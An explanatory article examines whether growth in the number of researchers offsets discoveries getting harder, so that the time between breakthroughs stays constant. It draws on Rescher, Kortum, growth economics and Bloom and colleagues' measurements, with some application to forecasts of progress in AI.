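# Does growth in research effort keep the time between scientific breakthroughs constant?

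## What does it mean for more researchers to offset harder discoveries?

As a science ages, its remaining problems tend to get harder, because people solve the easy ones first. The field also usually gains researchers, money and equipment. If the extra researchers make up for the extra difficulty, major advances keep arriving at about the same rate, and the gaps between past advances can help forecasters estimate when the next will come. Philosophers of science and economists have argued for decades over whether the two effects balance, and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on that balance.

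In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks whether the next great idea in AI will be harder to find than the last because researchers have already found the easier ones. He is optimistic because a field's workforce normally grows over time, which "usually causes time-between-advances to be approximately constant". He says the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace unprecedented for a scientific field and will grow faster still once AI systems can contribute to the work, so he expects the time between advances in AI to shorten. He makes this argument in a parenthesis and gives no figures to support it.

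### The terms

A breakthrough is an advance large enough to change what a field works on or can do. The interval is the calendar time between one breakthrough and the next of similar size.

The words "similar size" matter because Alexander does not treat all breakthroughs as equals. He lists the landmarks in the development of today's chatbots: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind large language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and in 2024 models that reason step by step before they answer. From 1967 onward the gaps are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, which would suggest a steep acceleration if the landmarks were equally important. But he asks separately how long the world must wait for something as revolutionary as the transformer and for something as revolutionary as deep learning.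 Once the smaller landmarks are excluded, too few remain to show any trend.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues in *Epistemology* (2003) that the great findings of each period matter about equally, but that later ones take more effort to make. He points out that a tiny discrepancy at the limit of what instruments can detect may overturn a whole theory, as happened to the physics before Einstein when experiments failed to detect the Earth's drift through the aether. François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes the same point in *The Singularity is not coming*, where each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next. He notes that one can equally well hold the difficulty fixed and say that the impact of discoveries shrinks. Measuring the interval between breakthroughs of similar size holds the impact fixed, so any increase in difficulty appears as more effort or more time.

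Research effort is the amount of research work done in a period, measured by the number of researchers or by spending divided by a researcher's wage. Research productivity is progress per unit of effort. If progress is measured in breakthroughs, productivity is the number of breakthroughs per researcher per year. The low-hanging-fruit effect is the fall in research productivity that occurs because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

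*The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, an older Astral Codex Ten post by Alexander, uses foragers at a new camp to illustrate why discoveries get harder. The first forager finds untouched ground at the edge of the camp and gathers 100 points' worth of food an hour, or 1,200 points in a twelve-hour day. A later forager must walk six hours to reach land that is only half bare, and she gathers 300 points in the six hours left, though she works as hard as the first and may well be more skilled. If foragers stumble on an unknown cave full of mushrooms, they will do as well for a time as the first arrivals did. Alexander thinks machine learning is such a cave, since Newton and Einstein had no computer chips to explore it with. How much harder discoveries have become thus depends on how long people have been working in a particular field, and a young field inside an old science may show little of the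 effect.

Research productivity can also fall for reasons other than discoveries getting harder. A growing field may recruit weaker researchers, or make good ones spend too much of their time on grant applications. The arithmetic below is the same whatever the cause.

### The arithmetic

Everything rests on an identity:

breakthroughs per year = researchers × breakthroughs per researcher per year

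The average interval, in years, is one divided by the result.

If a field has 1,000 researchers and makes one breakthrough a decade, each breakthrough takes 10,000 researcher-years of work. If the number of researchers then doubles, the change in the time between breakthroughs depends only on how their productivity changes.

| Productivity per researcher | Researchers | Researcher-years per breakthrough | Breakthroughs per year | Interval |
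|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Holds | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Halves | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Falls to a quarter | 2,000 | 40,000 | 0.05 | 20 years |

The new researchers exactly offset the harder discoveries only if productivity halves each time staff doubles. Over one doubling, a small deviation from this changes the interval only modestly. If productivity falls by 40 per cent instead of 50, a ten-year interval shortens to a little over eight years, and if it falls by 60 per cent, the interval lengthens to twelve and a half. Over many doublings, these deviations compound. After ten doublings of staff, a 40 per cent fall at each one shortens the interval to about a year and a half, while a 60 per cent fall at each lengthens it to more than ninety years. The claim that the interval stays approximately constant is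 therefore much more demanding when it covers a century than when it covers only the next interval.

These figures are averages, so individual gaps between breakthroughs will vary. If breakthroughs arrive at random at an average of one a decade, about two gaps in five will be shorter than five years and about one in seven will be longer than twenty. A single short or long gap is therefore weak evidence of which row of the table a field is in.

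In 2018, on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the null hypothesis. He gave the example of experimental psychology, which began with Wilhelm Wundt and a few friends. Suppose there were ten of them, and in one generation they found ten insights that each deserved a page in an introductory textbook. The field now has about a hundred thousand people, and nobody expects the present generation to find a hundred thousand such insights, so productivity per researcher must have fallen enormously.

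The argument works well against the row in which productivity holds, but it gives less support to the row in which productivity falls just enough to offset the growth in researchers. In the example, the number of researchers grew ten-thousandfold. If productivity fell ten-thousandfold, there would still be ten great insights per generation. A thousandfold fall would leave a hundred, and a hundred-thousandfold fall would leave one. None of these numbers is obviously absurd, and common sense cannot choose among them, so we need measurements to tell how closely the two effects cancel. Alexander concedes that the argument does not explain why output per researcher drops, and he compares it to saying that God would not design the universe that way.

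### Constant intervals, shorter intervals and steady growth

Three claims often run together in discussions of this subject, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

Alexander's general rule is that the interval stays constant, so a field that made one breakthrough a decade continues to make one a decade. A stronger claim is that the interval shortens because growing effort more than offsets growing difficulty. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post on the Progress Forum, makes this claim about the long run. It accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people have also become better at finding them, through more total effort and more efficient methods. It argues that if only difficulty mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had every easy discovery still ahead of them. Progress has instead been faster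 since then, so over the long run people's ability to find ideas must have grown faster than the difficulty, and the slower growth of the past fifty years is the exception. Alexander also expects the interval to shorten with AI, although he starts from a rule that it stays constant.

Another claim is that some measured quantity keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Inferring steady discovery from this growth requires an assumption about how much each discovery adds. Slate Star Codex reports that Michael Webb, one of the economists who study the question, defended the usual assumption to Alexander's circle at a conference. If somebody discovers a material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller along one dimension, a manufacturer can fit 5 per cent more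 of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. If every discovery is of that kind, constant percentage growth corresponds to a constant flow of discoveries. Fourteen of them roughly double the count, so doubling it every two years takes about seven discoveries a year throughout.

Suppose instead that each discovery added a fixed number of transistors. For the total to double every two years, each two-year period would then need twice as many discoveries as the one before, so the same growth curve would mean a rapidly shortening interval between discoveries. Webb's assumption seems more natural for chips, but it is still a choice of unit. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Webb and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges this, calling the definition convenient and remarking that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder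 to achieve.

Steady growth also doesn't imply steady breakthroughs. Several small improvements a year can keep growth steady for decades without any of them changing what the field works on, and a breakthrough may not affect the quantity being measured. So steady growth in crop yields or chip density is evidence about the overall balance between research effort and difficulty, but only indirect evidence about the time between breakthroughs.

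### Why forecasters care

The interval between breakthroughs matters when a forecast depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet. There is then no trend to extrapolate, so forecasters have to rely mostly on the record of earlier discoveries. The interval matters little if existing methods will reach the goal, because forecasters can extrapolate from the progress of those methods.

The disagreement over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system as broadly capable as a person, is partly about how fast research effort grows compared with how fast discoveries get harder. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both doubt that large language models can reach AGI. As Alexander describes their positions, LeCun thinks the first such systems may still use deep learning, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Many people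 conclude from doubts like these that AGI must be far off. Alexander replies that needing a new paradigm doesn't tell us how long it will take to find one. Nine years after the transformer, he uses a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law to estimate that something comparable will take about nine more years. But if the next idea takes four times as much work as the last and the staff has only doubled, the estimate should be nearer eighteen. If the staff has quadrupled and the work required has only doubled, it should be four or five.

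In *Scientific stagnation*, the essayist Gwern Branwen discusses a common objection to the idea of a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress driven by machines. The objection is that exponential growth in something like computing power may be cancelled out by matching growth in the difficulty of the remaining problems, so breakthroughs would not start to come faster and faster. Alexander uses the same cancellation to argue that the next breakthrough will not be long delayed.

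### From Planck to growth economics

The idea that discoveries get dearer is much older than the argument about AI. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, follows its history, and cites an essay on the economy of research that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1879. The physicist Max Planck later remarked that every advance in science makes the task that remains more difficult and demands more of the people who take it up. Rescher, in *Scientific Progress* (1978), named this Planck's principle of increasing effort. (It has no connection with the better-known "Planck's principle", according to which a new theory wins when its opponents die.)

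Rescher gave the principle a physical basis. He argued that scientists begin with the temperatures, pressures and energies near at hand, and once they have found what they can there, they must build instruments that reach more extreme conditions. *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (Rescher, 1996) compares this process to an arms race against nature, in which each new battle requires new equipment. Rescher also tried to work out how fast the effort needed for each discovery grows. According to Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who reached a similar result from a theoretical model, Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries seemed to come at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. From this he inferred a law of logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of cumulative effort yields the same number of further discoveries.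 Rescher thus started from the constant interval, which he took from the historical record, and set out to explain it.

In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. Research productivity is therefore constant, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, as in the row of the table where the interval falls to five years. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that American research effort had grown enormously while the growth rate had not risen. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) examined particular industries, products and firms, and found research productivity falling wherever they looked.

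Bloom and colleagues wrote growth as the product of research productivity and the number of researchers, which is the same identity with percentage growth in place of breakthroughs. In the earlier version, they also raised a possibility that the table above leaves out. Productivity in semiconductors may have dropped so fast because research effort there rose so fast, since more researchers work through the easier ideas sooner. If so, the number of researchers and their productivity don't cancel by coincidence, because hiring more people brings the next breakthrough closer but also makes the one after it harder.

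## Under what conditions does the time between breakthroughs stay constant?

Whether adding researchers keeps the time between breakthroughs constant depends on how fast discoveries get harder as past work accumulates. Rescher described this with a simple law of diminishing returns. The economist Samuel Kortum derived much the same law from the mathematics of record-breaking, and growth economists use a more general equation in which difficulty may rise quickly or slowly. The identity that research output equals the number of researchers times their productivity can't determine how fast difficulty rises, because it holds at any level of productivity.

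### Logarithmic returns

Let E stand for cumulative effort, meaning all the researcher-years a field has ever spent, and N for the number of breakthroughs it has made. Rescher's law is

N = k ln E

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant, larger in fields where discoveries are plentiful. Every doubling of E then adds the same number of breakthroughs, about 0.69 times k. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)*, the growth of knowledge is inversely proportional to the volume of information already at hand, which is the same law in terms of increments.

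If E grows at a steady rate g, ln E rises by g every year, so the field makes kg breakthroughs a year and the interval between them is 1/(kg). Suppose each doubling of cumulative effort brings one breakthrough. If effort grows by 7 per cent a year, it doubles about every ten years, so breakthroughs come about ten years apart. If effort grew twice as fast, they would come about five years apart. A field of a hundred people and a field of a hundred thousand have the same interval if they share the same k and the same growth rate, because the larger one has already used up more of the easy discoveries.

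With a fixed staff, E rises by the same amount each year, so it takes longer and longer to double. If such a field makes a breakthrough in year 10, the next ones come in years 20, 40 and 80. The time between breakthroughs grows in proportion to the field's age.

Rescher inferred the law from a steady flow of discoveries, so citing the law as evidence that the flow is steady would be circular. But Cotton-Barratt derived it from a theoretical model before he came across Rescher's work.

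Cotton-Barratt treats a field as a stock of separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work it takes to solve) and a benefit. He assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems take 10 to 100 researcher-years as take 100 to 1,000. He also assumes that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, the second group takes ten times as much work as the first and yields about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in total effort therefore produces as much progress as the previous tenfold increase, and each doubling produces as much as the previous doubling.

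Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt considers other orders in which they might tackle them. With perfect knowledge they would rank problems by benefit per unit of effort, and in complete ignorance they might work on all of them in parallel. Returns are roughly logarithmic in both cases, although the parallel case departs from the law as the problems run out. One of his examples has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. Under the law, the return on the next unit of effort would halve as total effort rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units, but it falls only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, which span a wider range of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that this departure matters much in practice, since most fields seem to raise more questions as they progress.

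His assumption that no discovery dwarfs the rest is harder to accept for breakthroughs. He makes it because returns would jump around any such discovery, so no smooth law could hold there. Hundreds of modest results may well follow a logarithmic curve on average while the few that changed the field arrive irregularly.

A constant interval also depends on the even spread of difficulties. If each tenfold band of difficulty held twice as many problems as the one before, the number solved would grow roughly as the fourth root of effort, and the interval would shrink as effort grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be better than logarithmic at the very start of a field and worse near its end.

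The best-known alternative to the logarithmic law is a square-root law, N = k√E, where N is the number of breakthroughs and E is cumulative effort. If cumulative effort doubles every ten years, the number of breakthroughs grows by 41 per cent a decade. A field that has had ten breakthroughs then makes about four in the next decade, six in the second and eight in the third, so the average interval falls from about two and a half years to just over one. With a fixed staff, the gaps lengthen under both laws, but more slowly under the square-root law, in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 instead of 1, 2, 4, 8. Wagner-Döbler, in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, found that a square-root law fitted the early phases of disciplines better.

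A review of Rescher's *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews attributes to him the view that knowledge grows as the logarithm of information, and adds that we must quadruple the information to double knowledge, but that requirement follows from the square-root law. Under a logarithmic law, doubling knowledge generally means squaring the information, for example going from a thousand items to a million. The review also reports Rescher's view that growth is slower for higher standards of quality. A single field could therefore show shrinking intervals between good results and constant intervals between first-rate ones.

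### Research as a search for records

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) derives diminishing returns from chance alone. Researchers in his model draw new techniques at random from a fixed pool of possibilities, and a draw counts as a breakthrough only if it beats every earlier draw. Later breakthroughs are harder because the best technique so far is harder to beat, not because researchers choose the easy discoveries first.

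The arithmetic is simple. Suppose researchers have made n draws and are about to make m more. Each of the n + m draws is equally likely to be the best of them all. The old record survives if the best lies among the first n, and the chance of that is

n / (n + m)

After 1,000 draws, a field needs 1,000 more for an even chance of a new record, or 9,000 more for a 90 per cent chance. These numbers are the same whether good techniques are common or rare in the pool, as long as the pool stays the same and exact ties don't occur.

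The physicist Joachim Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that the expected number of records after n draws is close to ln n + 0.58. This gives about seven and a half records in the first thousand draws and only seven more by the millionth, which is Rescher's law again, with k equal to one. Krug also points out that when draws come at a constant rate, the record before a late one is expected to have come about halfway through the search up to that point, but the expected wait for the next record is infinite because a few enormously long waits dominate the average.

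Records arrive at a steady rate if the cumulative number of draws grows exponentially. Starting from n draws and growing at rate g, the total after t years is n × e^(gt), and the chance that the record from the first n draws still stands is e^(−gt). The mean wait for a new record is therefore always 1/g years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has grown by 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s, which would give a mean wait of 23 years. In a field growing at 25 per cent a year, the mean wait would be four years.

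*Records in stochastic processes* (2012) credits Yang with showing that in any exponentially growing population, records eventually occur at a constant rate. Yang wanted in 1975 to explain why athletes break records so often. According to Krug, Yang estimated that the population grew by about 8 per cent between one Olympics and the next. At that rate, each event should see a record only about once in thirteen or fourteen Games. Athletes break records far more often, so Yang concluded that population growth could not be the explanation.

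Ballerini and Resnick therefore let the athletes improve steadily. Krug reports that this also leads to a constant record rate, even when the number of athletes does not grow. The equivalent in research would be better instruments and methods, which raise the quality of the average draw. A constant interval between breakthroughs is thus weak evidence that a growing workforce has offset harder discoveries, since a fixed workforce with steadily improving tools could produce the same pattern. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, the forerunner of the 1997 article, leaves out such improvement for simplicity, but suggests that one could add it by letting successful research shift the pool of undiscovered techniques.

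Kortum built the model to explain why the number of American patents stayed roughly constant over four decades while, he reports, research employment rose sixfold. In his model, the patent rate is proportional to current research divided by the stock of past research. When research grows exponentially, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so the patent rate becomes constant. Another possible explanation is that inventors had begun to patent a smaller share of their discoveries. The surveys of research managers that Kortum cites do not support this, but he leaves the question open.

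In the model, researchers search for better versions of many products. When research grows at 4.3 per cent a year, records for any one product come 23 years apart on average, but in a field with ten such products they come every 2.3 years on average. The interval therefore depends on how broadly the field is defined. It also depends on what is counted, because a record can be patented even if it is only slightly better than the previous best.

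Steady breakthroughs of similar size require a further assumption about the pool. Kortum proves that the average percentage gain from a new record stays the same as the previous best rises only if the draws follow a Pareto distribution. This distribution has a long upper tail with the same shape at every scale. If one record in ten doubles the previous best when techniques are primitive, one in ten still does when techniques are a thousand times better.

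Most familiar distributions have thinner tails. If the draws follow an exponential distribution, each record exceeds the previous one by the same absolute amount on average, so the percentage gain shrinks. Records still arrive at a steady rate, but each 15 per cent advance takes about 15 per cent longer than the last.

Kortum has no independent evidence that ideas follow a Pareto distribution. He chooses it because American productivity had grown steadily while patenting was flat, so the model assumes the steady growth. When he sets the gain from a typical record-breaking idea to match econometric estimates, industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of observed productivity growth.

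*On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017), written as part of a 72-hour exercise, compares the timing of 5,278 records in 171 series from sports, games, biological evolution and technology. Almost none of the series fit a model of independent draws at a constant rate from an unchanging pool. Technology improved fastest, and it was the only domain where records tended to come at an accelerating pace. Exceptions within technology included the cost of gene sequencing and the performance of supercomputers, where records came at an even pace. But both improved consistently from year to year, so the even spacing may partly reflect how often they were measured. Because the series include every record, large or small, they are better evidence about steady improvement than about breakthroughs.

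### The idea production function

Growth economists usually describe technology by its level, A, and don't count separate discoveries. The equation they use goes back to Jones's work of 1995, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

g_A = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, and δ is a constant that only sets the scale. The other two symbols, λ and β, represent the economic assumptions.

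The exponent λ determines how much a larger staff speeds up progress at any one moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

The exponent β determines how quickly progress makes further progress harder. If β is 3, the same number of researchers can achieve only an eighth of the growth rate after technology doubles. If β is zero, progress doesn't get harder, and with λ equal to 1 the equation becomes Romer's.

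Now let effort grow at a steady rate g_S. If technology is also to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant, so the growth of S^λ must exactly offset the growth of A^β. That means λ × g_S = β × g_A, or

g_A = λ × g_S / β

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research and write it as r. It is the percentage rise in technology that a 1 per cent rise in cumulative research effort eventually brings. If λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 4.2 per cent a year, then r is a third and technology grows by 1.4 per cent a year. If a 15 per cent improvement in technology counts as a breakthrough, one arrives every ten years.

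A field that starts off this path moves towards it. If technology is growing faster than λ × g_S / β, difficulty rises faster than added staff can make up for, and growth slows. If technology is growing more slowly than that, the added staff more than make up for the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up. So for any positive β, productivity per researcher eventually halves each time the staff doubles. The size of β only affects the length of the interval between breakthroughs. If effort grows at 4.2 per cent, breakthroughs come about every three years when β is 1 and every twenty when β is 6.

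The adjustment takes time, however. The table starts from the example's ten-year interval and shows how long the next four breakthroughs take if research effort changes in year zero.

| Research effort from year zero | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at 4.2% a year | 10.0 years | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Doubles at once, then grows at 4.2% | 5.5 years | 6.5 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 10 |
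| Grows at 8.4% instead | 8.5 years | 6.8 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Stays frozen | 12.4 years | 18.9 | 28.7 | 43.6 | Lengthens without limit |

A sudden doubling of staff nearly halves the wait for the next breakthrough, but the interval eventually returns to its old length, leaving the field about sixteen years ahead of where it would have been. Doubling the growth rate shortens the first wait by less but has a lasting effect, eventually reducing the interval to five years.

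If research effort stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate halves to 0.7 per cent after about 24 years. At that pace, a 15 per cent advance takes twenty years instead of ten. Each 15 per cent advance takes about 52 per cent longer than the one before, since 1.15 cubed is 1.52.

At 4.2 per cent growth, a field takes about sixteen years to close half of a small gap between its current pace and its steady pace, compared with less than three years at 25 per cent growth. A slowly growing field whose funding changes direction every decade may therefore never settle into a constant interval, even if the equation describes it perfectly.

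It is often unclear which researchers to count in S. Erdil and colleagues point out that for computer chess, one could count the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on programs that play games. The narrow count tends to grow much faster in a new field because it starts from almost nothing, so it implies a smaller r. Erdil and colleagues also found that in many cases, no measure of inputs made the equation fit significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect.

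### The common requirement

Rescher's law can be derived from the idea production function. With λ equal to 1 and a long history of research, A^β is proportional to cumulative effort, E, so ln A rises linearly with ln E. If every 15 per cent rise in A is a breakthrough, the number of breakthroughs rises as ln E. If a breakthrough is instead a fixed absolute rise in A, and β is 2, the number rises as the square root of E. The two laws can thus describe the same history but count breakthroughs differently. Erdil and colleagues make a related point about efficiency data, where it may be unclear whether to put a measure, its logarithm or its exponential into the equation.

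Whether the time between breakthroughs stays constant also depends on how research effort grows. If a field adds the same number of researchers every year, its cumulative effort grows roughly as the square of time. Breakthroughs would then arrive at regular intervals if their number rises with the square root of cumulative effort. If their number rises with the logarithm instead, the intervals would lengthen in proportion to the field's age. Constant intervals require logarithmic returns only when effort grows by a steady percentage. Most of the argument assumes steady percentage growth because research staff and spending have grown roughly that way over long periods.

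Economic incentives might sustain such growth across a whole economy. In Kortum's model, a better technique is worth more in a larger economy because people use it to produce more goods. As the population grows, the value of a patent rises as fast as the cost of finding one, so it stays profitable to keep a constant fraction of people in research. Without growth in either the population or people's skills, everyone in the model eventually stops doing research and productivity stops growing.

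A single field can grow much faster than the population for a while by attracting people and money from elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt notes that a field's share of the economy cannot increase exponentially forever. In the record model, if a field's growth slowed from 25 per cent a year to 4.3 per cent, the mean wait between breakthroughs would eventually lengthen from four years to 23, even with the same pool of ideas. The field could avoid this only if its tools kept improving or it found another source of effort, such as AI systems that do research themselves.

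## Has a growing research workforce kept technological progress steady?

Because nobody counts breakthroughs each year, economists have tested the balance between research effort and difficulty using measures that people do record, such as transistors per chip, bushels per acre, deaths from heart disease and the output of whole economies. In the best-known test, Bloom and colleagues estimated how much research went into each of several fields and compared it with how fast the field improved. Effort grew enormously in almost every field, while improvement held steady in some, slowed in others and sped up in a few.

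### Counting researchers and progress

Companies and governments usually report research effort as spending, so Bloom and colleagues divide that spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. This gives the effective number of researchers, which is the number of people the budget could hire. If a laboratory's budget and salaries both double, the number stays the same. Money spent on equipment counts as the people it could have hired, and a less able recruit on a lower salary counts as less than one researcher. This helps to show whether discoveries are getting harder or recruits are getting less able. But as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. Graduate pay would then understate the cost of hiring a good researcher, and the measure would exaggerate the growth in effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they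 used national income per person instead of graduate pay.

Outside medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually measures progress as annual percentage growth. If growth holds steady, measured productivity must fall by the same factor that effort rises, so the paper's reported declines in productivity are large mainly because effort rose so much. The rate of progress has to be examined to see how well the extra effort offset the difficulty.

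### Chips, crops and medicine

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year, continuously compounded, between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues add up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and find that research effort rose 18-fold over the same period. Because they treat the growth rate as constant, they conclude that research productivity fell 18-fold.

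The size of the increase depends on whose research is counted. Effort rose eightfold if each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broad count. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, because the firm did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Using Intel's figures alone would make research productivity appear to fall by 13.6 per cent a year, twice the industry's rate of 6.8 per cent.

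The crop figures cover corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, whose yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year on average. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on better seed rose about sixfold for wheat and 23-fold for corn and soybeans. The increases are much smaller when research on herbicides and pesticides is included. For cotton, the rise shrinks from nearly elevenfold to 1.7-fold, making it the only crop whose research productivity went up.

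Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life saved. They multiply the share of deaths that a disease causes, the years its victims lose on average, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes a fifth of all deaths, its victims lose ten years on average, and its death rate falls by 5 per cent, the gain is a tenth of a year per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. The gain from cancer research reached about 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990, but had dropped to about 60 by the 2000s.

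"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" lacks data on research spending for each disease, so it measures effort by the number of scientific papers on the disease, or only those that report clinical trials. Scientists may have published more papers over time from the same amount of work, which would exaggerate the growth in effort. The cancer death rates come from five-year survival, which earlier diagnosis can improve without delaying any deaths. Both problems make the medical results less reliable than those for crops.

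The last column of the table is the change in effort multiplied by the change in productivity, which gives the rate of progress at the end of the period relative to the start. The crop rows use research on seed only, and the disease rows use clinical trials.

| Case | Period | Research effort rose | Research productivity fell | Final rate of progress, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
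| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 1.0 (assumed) |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 0.44 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 1.25 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.8 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 0.52 |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.9 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 0.72 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 0.96 |

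Heart disease is the only measured case in which the two effects almost exactly cancelled. If an advance of a given size took ten years at the start, it would take between about three and a half years (for cancer as a whole) and nearly 23 years (for corn) at the end. If research productivity had stayed constant, every one of these fields would have sped up by a factor of six to 24. The extra effort roughly offset the added difficulty, leaving the pace in each field within a factor of three of where it started. The ratios depend on the first and last years chosen, particularly for cancer, where research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

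New drug approvals are closer to a count of discoveries. Bloom and colleagues count the new molecular entities, meaning drugs with a new active ingredient, that American regulators approve each year. Between 1970 and 2015, research effort in the industry grew by 6 per cent a year, while the number of approvals per effective researcher fell by 3.5 per cent a year. This ratio had fallen elevenfold by 2007, but approvals then picked up, and by 2014 the overall fall was fivefold. Only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes, so the count mixes important discoveries with minor ones.

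### Firms and the whole economy

A few fields might not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also examined American companies listed on the stock market. Among 469 firms followed over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, while research productivity, measured as sales growth per unit of effort, fell 9.2-fold. Productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms. These figures are weak evidence about discovery, because a firm's sales growth also slows when it runs out of new customers. Bloom and colleagues left out decades in which a firm shrank, since bad ideas rarely explain shrinking sales. When they kept those firms and treated their growth as 1 per cent a year, productivity still fell about eightfold.

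Falling productivity in every existing field would matter less if researchers kept opening new ones. Electricity and the combustion engine replaced steam power, and semiconductors and gene editing came later. Bloom told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that it seemed obvious that individual areas slow down, and that the real question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. His team used national figures to test this. If opening new fields took no more effort than before, economic growth should have risen along with the number of researchers.

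"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress across the whole economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital doesn't explain. It measures research effort by American investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold, so growth in total factor productivity slowed by a factor of about 1.8. Research productivity fell by about 56 per cent each time effort doubled, while a fall of 50 per cent would have kept growth steady. A 15 per cent improvement in total factor productivity that once took ten years would now take about eighteen.

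Rising research effort offset falling research productivity more fully in some decades than in others. From the 1980s to the 2000s, productivity fell by a factor of 1.7, entirely because effort rose. Growth held steady over those decades, helped by a rebound in the 1990s. It had slowed before the 1980s.

National figures also don't rule out the possibility that all the extra researchers went into improving existing products, while a constant number kept creating new ones as productively as before. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, because they know of no economic reason why the second group would stay the same size as the population grew, but they say future research should consider it. If this were true, we could learn little about the time between discoveries that open new fields from the falling productivity of research as a whole.

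### How quickly progress makes further progress harder

Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year in chips and 5 per cent in the economy as a whole, but chips were also improving more than twenty times as fast. To allow for this difference, Bloom and colleagues estimate β, which measures how much harder further progress becomes for a given amount of progress already made. β is only 0.2 for chips, which makes them look less exhausted than the economy as a whole, where the estimate is 3.4 in the 2017 working paper and 3.1 in the version published in 2020. The 2017 estimates for the seed research in the table are 7.2 for corn, 6.8 for wheat, 6.3 for soybeans and 2.5 for cotton.

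When the economy's level of technology doubles, the next gain of a given percentage takes more than eight times as much research, whereas when a chip's transistor count doubles, it takes only about 15 per cent more. But transistor counts doubled more than twenty times, and these small increases compounded into an 18-fold rise in the research required. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept paying for this research because better chips are useful in so many industries.

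These estimates depend on how progress is measured and which research is included. If we counted transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, the growth rate would halve and β would double to 0.4, even though the research was the same. Including research on crop protection lowers β from 7.2 to 4.5 for corn and makes it negative for cotton. All the estimates assume that researchers don't reduce one another's output (λ equal to 1), but research productivity still fell when Bloom and colleagues tried a lower value.

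### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a constant percentage improvement, and by that measure the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, shows how much this result depends on the definition. If every idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,197-fold over the same period, because chips gained transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, while the number of researchers rose only 18-fold.

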